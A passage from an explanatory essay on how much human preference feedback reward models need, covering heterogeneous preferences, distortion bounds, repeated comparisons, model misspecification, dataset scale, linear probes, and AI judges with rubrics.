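To obtain such examples, researchers could give the nurse a goal, such as finding the fastest route, and record her mistakes. If they assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing her own goals, they can use her behaviour to infer those goals. For the confident reply, researchers could similarly tell the labellers which reply is correct and ask them to choose again. If nearly all of them switch, confidence probably misled them. Treating the second answer as the real preference is still a normative assumption, but few people would object to it. Researchers also have to ask this second question, because more answers to the original one could not replace it.

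### When people disagree

Systematic error can arise even if every individual answers exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose someone asks for a recipe. Reply A includes a long list of allergens and reply B leaves it out. A quarter of users have allergies and prefer A by a gap of 6. The rest find the list tedious and prefer B by a gap of 1. The average gap favours A:

0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

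But if each user makes one comparison, the share that picks A is

0.25 × 99.8% + 0.75 × 26.9% ≈ 45%.

B wins most comparisons, so a single Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher reward. The allergic users care six times as much, but this barely affects the count, because even a person with a gap of 6 can't choose A more than 100% of the time. A would also win 45% of comparisons in a population where everyone preferred B by about 0.2, and B would be the better reply on average there. No method can distinguish the two populations from single anonymous answers.

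Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this problem is general. With two or more types of user, no method can learn the ranking of replies by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even infinitely many of them. The usual methods instead rank replies by their Borda count, the chance that a random user prefers the reply to a randomly drawn alternative.

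The Borda count depends on which alternatives people happen to see. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of user give three replies these rewards:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Reply 2 has the highest average reward. It also has the highest Borda count when reply 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two appear equally often. If reply 3 makes up 4%, reply 1 has the highest Borda count, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

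Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated each political group's rewards from its answers, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top choice for 136. The comparisons were calculated from a model, so the figures show that realistic disagreements can cause the problem, but they don't measure how often it occurs in RLHF.

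### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. Each person's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a reward gap of β. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

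(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The proof hides one special reply among many ordinary ones. With β = 5, suppose about 20% of people give the special reply a utility of 1 and the others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special reply 0 and each ordinary reply 0.1. With these proportions, every reply wins half of its comparisons against every other. The comparisons therefore give no information about which reply is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each ordinary reply is 0.08.

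Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, confirm that the limit applies at every sample size, even if the learner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The learner could avoid it if people's utilities were known to follow a simpler pattern. For example, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features and obtains bounds that depend on the number of features instead of the number of candidate replies.

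Gölz and colleagues find that the choice of method matters too. For large β, RLHF's distortion can be at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the example they use to prove this, most comparisons involve a reply the original model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gives inaccurate scores to the two replies the assistant has to choose between.

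They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It does this without fitting a reward. Its distortion never exceeds the formula above, with or without the penalty. That is the best possible guarantee from single answers, but for β = 5 it ensures only 39% of the best average utility.

All these results assume that a reward gap means the same thing for everyone. But someone who always gives the same answer may just be decisive, while someone with more at stake may waver. If so, the average gap doesn't measure what people gain or lose, and comparisons alone won't correct the error.

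### Asking the same person again

In the recipe example, asking each person twice can distinguish the two populations. About 30% of people would choose A both times in the population with allergies, compared with only 20% in the population where everyone slightly prefers B. A few hundred people answering twice are enough to detect this difference, which one answer each wouldn't reveal even with a million people. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people disagree, then use that estimate to correct the fitted rewards. The correction is approximate because two answers per person can't determine the average in every population.

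Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each person must compare the same two replies to rank them correctly by average utility. The obvious method estimates the difference in utility between the replies for each person, limits each estimate to the permitted range, and averages the results. If someone's true difference is already the largest permitted, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so the average is biased. The number of comparisons per person needed to overcome this bias grows like 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right.

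One of their better methods gives each person a score of

H(W) − H(k − W), where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and H(0) = 0.

If the person picks A with probability p, the expected score is the sum of (p^j − (1 − p)^j)/j for j from 1 to k. These are the first k terms of an infinite series that sums to the person's reward gap. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as k grows, so on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions are enough. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case, but a method that varies the number of repetitions at random needs only a constant number on average.

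Large gaps make the constants worse because they take many answers to measure. In the recipe example, which has a gap of 6, this score would still put B first after ten answers per person and would put A slightly ahead after eleven. Few users would answer the same question eleven times, and those who did might repeat their first answer, but the theorem requires independent answers. Actual datasets have far fewer answers per person. Aiyer and Shao cite data from Arena, a website where users compare replies from anonymous language models. In that data, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

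### Finding out who is answering

Knowing each person's type can replace repeated answers. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one person of every type compares each pair of replies, and show that the learner can recover the average reward from the unanimous cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

(chance that all pick A) / (chance that all pick B) = e^(sum of their gaps).

For the recipe, a representative panel would have one person with an allergy and three without. Their gaps add up to 6 − 3 = 3, so unanimous panels favour A by about 20 to 1. Dividing 3 by the four people gives the correct average gap, 3/4. But only 2% of panels are unanimous, so 40,000 answers from 10,000 panels leave about 200 usable results.

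Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly on such data and converges to the right policy must discard every disagreement. Developers can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models, but they must then train and store all of them. In a test with a Llama 3 model and three simulated types, using only unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. This method also used more labels, because the researchers kept drawing them for each pair until all three types agreed.

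An assistant that knows which groups its users belong to may not need a compromise. It could include the allergen list for people with allergies and omit it for everyone else. Brodkey and colleagues give a method that learns such a policy from one comparison per person, even if the groups overlap. The method guarantees each group the same limit on distortion that Nash learning guarantees the whole population, and the distortion approaches 1 if the group's members share a favourite reply. The number of comparisons required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

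They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the best single choice for that group would have been 8% better than what it received, instead of 28%. Like the personalised rewards described earlier, the method depends on the groups being predictive of what people want. If they aren't, the original limit still applies.

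### What a model learns when its assumptions are false

Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to any set of comparisons, including ones that no reward function could produce. Suppose one third of people rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, one third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no set of rewards can reproduce.

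Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitted model converges to the closest approximation the Bradley–Terry formula allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ, and weight each pair by how often people compared it. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the model gives every reply the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. If they never compare C with A, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that 80% of people will prefer A to C, when the true figure is 33%. More comparisons of those two pairs will never correct this error.

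Pukdee and colleagues also find that the formula does hold when the preferred and rejected replies to each request come from two separate sources and the choice of one doesn't affect the choice of the other. Developers can meet this condition by generating good and bad replies separately, but they may violate it if they create the preferred reply by editing the rejected one.

The researchers tested the effect of a false formula by training networks on artificial preferences and increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. When the formula was true, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When it was false, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned rewards came as close to their target as they did when the formula was true. Most of the remaining 6.6 points came from the formula itself.

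Even when the formula is true, the comparisons must connect the replies, as Chen and Tan's result on offline feedback implies. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the learner can't tell whether C is better than A. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a connectivity degree. For any two candidate reward functions, they divide how much the functions disagree on the pairs people compared by how much the functions disagree on the replies that matter in use. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio, and it is zero in this example. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity measures much the same thing as coverage. If connectivity is low but not zero, more comparisons do help, but the error bound is inversely proportional to connectivity.

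The researchers calculated connectivity for four public datasets relative to a common test based on UltraFeedback. They trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset, using features from a frozen Llama model. The margin in the table is the size of the learned reward gaps.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Margin | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
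| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the two datasets with the lowest connectivity, did worse than the others. But both datasets also concentrate on safety, while the test covers general requests. Connectivity doesn't predict the exact order either. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but did slightly better than HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback did best despite having lower connectivity than SHP, perhaps because its margins were larger. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity, subject matter and margin size. Every model had the same number of comparisons, so the difference of eight percentage points between the best and the worst must come from something other than the amount of feedback.

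## How much feedback do present systems use, and what does more of it buy?

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings of replies to about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Some newer datasets are much larger, mainly because their developers found labels they didn't have to pay people for.

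In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public pairs, more than 99% of which contain text written by language models. They kept 26 million after checking the labels, mostly by machine.

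| Year | System | Labels from people | Labels from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | rankings for 33,000 prompts | none |
| 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta's own data) | 1.4 million pairs | none |
| 2025 | WorldPM | 15 million pairs, from votes | none |
| 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | fewer than 500,000 pairs | about 25 million pairs |

The true number of human labels in the last row may be far below 500,000. Liu and colleagues report that fewer than twenty annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000.

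The companies behind the leading commercial models publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built its training data, and there appears to be no public count of the human comparisons used to train the leading models of 2026. Some research groups still disclose their figures. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 55,000 pairs from a public pool of about 109,000. The pool includes pairs judged by professional annotators and pairs that match a working program with a deliberately broken one, which need no human judge. The last stage of training used only 5,000 pairs, each of which an earlier version of the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

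### More comparisons on familiar tasks

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much a model's replies improve as the number of comparisons grows. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of people, labelled 300 pairs of replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model scored its picks. The same language model wrote the replies for training and testing, so the test data were close to the training data.

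The best average gain over an unselected reply followed the formula

gain ≈ a + b × √(ln n),

where n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants. This curve flattens quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 raises √(ln n) by 0.42. Going from 300,000 to three million would raise it by only 0.31, and would take 2.7 million extra comparisons instead of 5,400. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the results, while growth in proportion to √n explained 80.3%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't settle the exact shape. The pattern also held when random errors reversed about a third of the labels.

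Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a theory in which every reply has an independent random reward with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all replies would suit any given prompt, no method can use n comparisons to gain more than

σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pn)).

With p = 1, this limit rises from 3.8σ at 600 comparisons to 5.2σ at 300,000. But if rewards are independent, a comparison gives no information about replies outside it, and a learner can only reuse good replies it has already seen. The reward models in the experiment had never seen the test replies, so they must have learned something more general. The theory predicts the right curve but doesn't explain how the models learned this.

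The experiment's larger datasets had more prompts as well as more comparisons. The smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so some of the gain may have come from the wider range of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

More data can also correct a reward model's shortcuts, such as favoring longer answers. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model was right 82% of the time when the longer answer was better, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one was. With more data, its accuracy stayed about level when the longer answer was better. When the shorter answer was better, its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

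More feedback doesn't help if the labels are poor. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data and saw no improvement. But with 290,000 checked pairs, an eight-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

They also tested what makes a human check useful. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, they raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also saw a guideline written for that pair, the score reached 72.1. When they could use search engines and language models as well, it reached 74.2. This fits the earlier example of labellers who reward confidence because they don't check the facts. Giving such labellers a way to check can help more than asking them for more judgments.

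### More comparisons on unfamiliar tasks

Wang and colleagues tested their models on twelve datasets from outside the forum that supplied the votes. The results depended on the kind of test:

- When the task was to spot planted errors or irrelevant replies, models of every size kept improving as the number of training pairs grew.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The seven-billion one improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5-billion one did not generalise to any.
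- On tests of opinion, such as which chatbot reply users liked better, no model kept improving with more data.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the opinion tests conflict with what their models learned from the votes. The models relied less on length as training went on, while some of the tests favour longer replies. With scores adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the seven-billion-parameter model on most of these tests, but neither model's scores improved with more data.

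The source of the labels mattered too. With 800,000 pairs from each forum, a model trained on Reddit votes correctly predicted users' choices between chatbot replies 55.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for one trained on StackExchange votes. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 62.9%, so people seem to value some of the same things in mathematical answers and ordinary conversation.

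Most other evidence about new tasks comes from reward-model benchmarks, which have weaknesses of their own. Liu and colleagues found that as models' scores on RewardBench, an early benchmark, rose from about 80% to over 90%, their scores on other tests did not consistently improve. Sixteen of RewardBench's top twenty models shared a base model or very similar training data. Models score about 20 points lower on average on a newer version, RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts written by people.

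High scores can also depend on style. On RM-Bench, one 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the correct reply in 92% of easy pairs but 54% of pairs where the wrong reply had the better style. Liu and colleagues' best standard model scored 97% on the easy pairs and 87% on the others.

The benchmarks' labels can also be wrong. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for the RMB benchmark, although people checked them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports obvious label errors in the Chinese part of PPE, a benchmark that uses votes from the Arena website.

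A benchmark may also resemble a training dataset more than its name suggests, so choosing a dataset by that benchmark alone can lead to poor results on others. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored highest on PPE's human votes, at 69.4%, but it scored 52.2% on RewardBench 2, where the model trained on the best dataset scored 66.7%.

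### Why a few hundred labels can go a long way

A language model has to represent many properties of a text to predict it well, such as its topic, its tone and whether its steps follow from one another. If these features already separate good replies from bad ones, labels are needed only to set the weight on each feature, as in the weighted-sum case analysed earlier.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 labelled pairs to fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's features that leaves the model itself unchanged. With a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, the probe correctly predicted 75% of preferences in the Nectar dataset, 62% in UltraFeedback and 58% in HH-RLHF. The last figure is low, but human annotators agree with one another on only about 63% of HH-RLHF.

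When asked directly which reply was better, the same model did no better than chance on any of the three datasets, so its features contained information that its answers didn't reflect. Memorised labels are an unlikely explanation, because a probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, reached 78% on that dataset.

Galatolo and Beloucif then used probes to label up to 50,000 further pairs and trained language models on those labels. They used an AI judge to compare the results on HH-RLHF with those of direct training on human labels. For four of five models, the probe's labels gave better results than direct training on 500 or 1,000 human labels, but direct training on 2,500 gave better results for all five. With the probe, 500 human labels were therefore as useful as between 1,000 and 2,500 used directly, a two- to fivefold reduction. The probe's mistakes did less harm with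 some other training methods, so the reduction may be larger with those.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests the features more directly by keeping the probe and the labels the same and changing only the reward model. The standard reward model had learned from a weaker model's labels. A second training method aimed to preserve more of what pretraining had taught. A probe on the second model's features was 4.1 points more accurate than one on the standard model's features on the dataset that supplied the labels. On two datasets it had never seen, the gains were 4.9 and 0.9 points.

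Researchers can even train a probe without preference labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains one on top of a fixed model that reads both images and text. One version learns to score captions from the web above altered copies of them. For the same number of pairs, the probe learned more from automatically made pairs like these than from a curated preference dataset. People still wrote the original captions, and the researchers decided what counts as making a caption worse.

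Forum votes can improve the features further. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter language model on three preference datasets, with and without first training it on the 15 million votes. The table gives accuracy on three tests, without and then with the votes.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot users' choices | Mathematics | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 69.4% → 70.3% |
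| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 69.6% → 68.4% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

In mathematics, 7,000 pairs with the votes gave a better result than 100,000 without them. The votes helped less as the fine-tuning data grew, and they made little difference on harmlessness. The largest dataset also did worst on harmlessness, by about nine points. A reward model trained on 800,000 comparisons can therefore do worse on a particular requirement than one trained on 7,000 different comparisons. The three datasets differ in content and quality as well as size, so this doesn't show that more data caused the lower score.

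A model's features can also lose distinctions during alignment. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many cultures. Preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average features in a pretrained model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the aligned version. Developers might therefore need more labels to serve a group whose preferences differ from those of the original labellers if they start from an aligned model rather than a pretrained one.

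### Replacing people's answers

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model picks the less harmful of two replies according to written principles. People wrote the principles and still compared replies for helpfulness. Many developers have since used language models as judges more widely, so it matters how closely these judges agree with people.

A model's measured agreement with preference labels depends on who supplied them. In Galatolo and Beloucif's tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with 90% of the labels in Nectar and 71% in UltraFeedback, both labeled by GPT-4, but only 47% in HH-RLHF, which was labeled by people. The two higher figures may therefore measure agreement between two AI systems, while the 47% partly reflects how often people disagree about the right labels for HH-RLHF.

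Liu and colleagues compared several ways of labelling with their own human-verified answers. They separated objective questions from subjective ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

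A language model guided by human examples agreed with the verified answers more often than people working without AI tools did. But the annotators who produced those answers had used AI tools and guidelines drafted by language models, so the comparison favours labellers who work the same way. The annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which reply was better. This method still needs people to supply the verified examples and the rules for judging.

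*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small check that compared four AI judges with people who didn't know which model had written which reply. A majority of the AI judges preferred a newly trained model to its predecessor in 63.3% of cases and the predecessor in 13.3%. A majority of the people preferred the new model in 50.7% of cases and the old one in 8.7%. Excluding ties, both groups favoured the new model more than 80% of the time, but people called many more ties. The people were not experts, so the check is weak evidence about tasks that require expertise.

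Rubrics make the judge's task more specific. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a rubric as a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides separately whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score combines these decisions according to their weights. For a medical question, a rubric might give five points for naming the right treatment and two for mentioning its main side effect.

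If people had to write a new rubric for every prompt, their work would again grow with the number of situations. Developers therefore have language models write the rubrics, but they usually need human input of another kind:

- In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes each rubric from a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's advice. Rubrics written this way matched human preferences better than those written without a reference. Training with rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice science test that uses no rubric.
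- In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a language model proposes five rubrics for each labelled pair. The method revises or discards any that don't lead a second judge to the original label. The remaining human input is the labelled pairs. Passing this check shows that a rubric works for the pair it came from, but not that it works elsewhere.

Without such input, rubrics can make a reward model less accurate. *C2* (2026) reports that one reward model's accuracy fell to 52.8% when it wrote its own rubrics. The paper proposes training on misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.5%, as good as the result with rubrics from a model four times its size.

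*Open Rubric System* provides the best evidence that rubrics work on new tasks. On four benchmarks, its rubric-based judgments agreed with human preferences more often than those of strong conventional reward models. The data used to refine the rubrics was kept separate from all four benchmarks, though one of them, the Chinese part of PPE, contains label errors.

### Observed counts and theoretical ones

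The finite-class formula would require about 1.8 trillion correct answers for an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Liu and colleagues used 26 million pairs, tens of thousands of times fewer. The gap is also large for linear probes. The bound for a weighted sum of a thousand features is about 2.6 million comparisons under the assumptions used earlier (reward gaps of at most 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1). Galatolo and Beloucif used 500, on a model with about a thousand features in each layer.

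But the bounds and the experiments aren't directly comparable. With as many comparisons as the bound requires, the learner estimates reward gaps accurately whatever the true weights are. The probe had to work only for the preferences in three datasets, and it chose wrongly in a quarter to two fifths of pairs. The probe's success suggests that a few combinations of features account for much of what those labellers wanted. It doesn't show that 500 labels would be enough for another objective, or for an error of 5%.

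Good average accuracy is also weak evidence of accuracy in rare situations, such as the earlier example of a drug-combination question that makes up one in 100,000 requests. A random sample of 2,985 requests, the number of test items in RewardBench, would have only about a 3% chance of including one.

A very large training set might include some pairs about drug combinations, about 260 of the 26 million if the set matched real use. However, part of Liu and colleagues' automatic filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on the human-verified data. If that model scores answers about drug combinations wrongly, the filter will discard correct labels and may keep wrong ones. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the labels on the pairs it kept, but that figure is also an average, so agreement on drug combinations could be lower.

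Once developers know which rare requests matter, they could instead collect labels specifically for those requests. At the 10 to 70 cents per pair that Liu and colleagues report, 300 comparisons about drug combinations would cost at most $210. Pharmacists would charge more, but the total would still be small next to the cost of a large general dataset.
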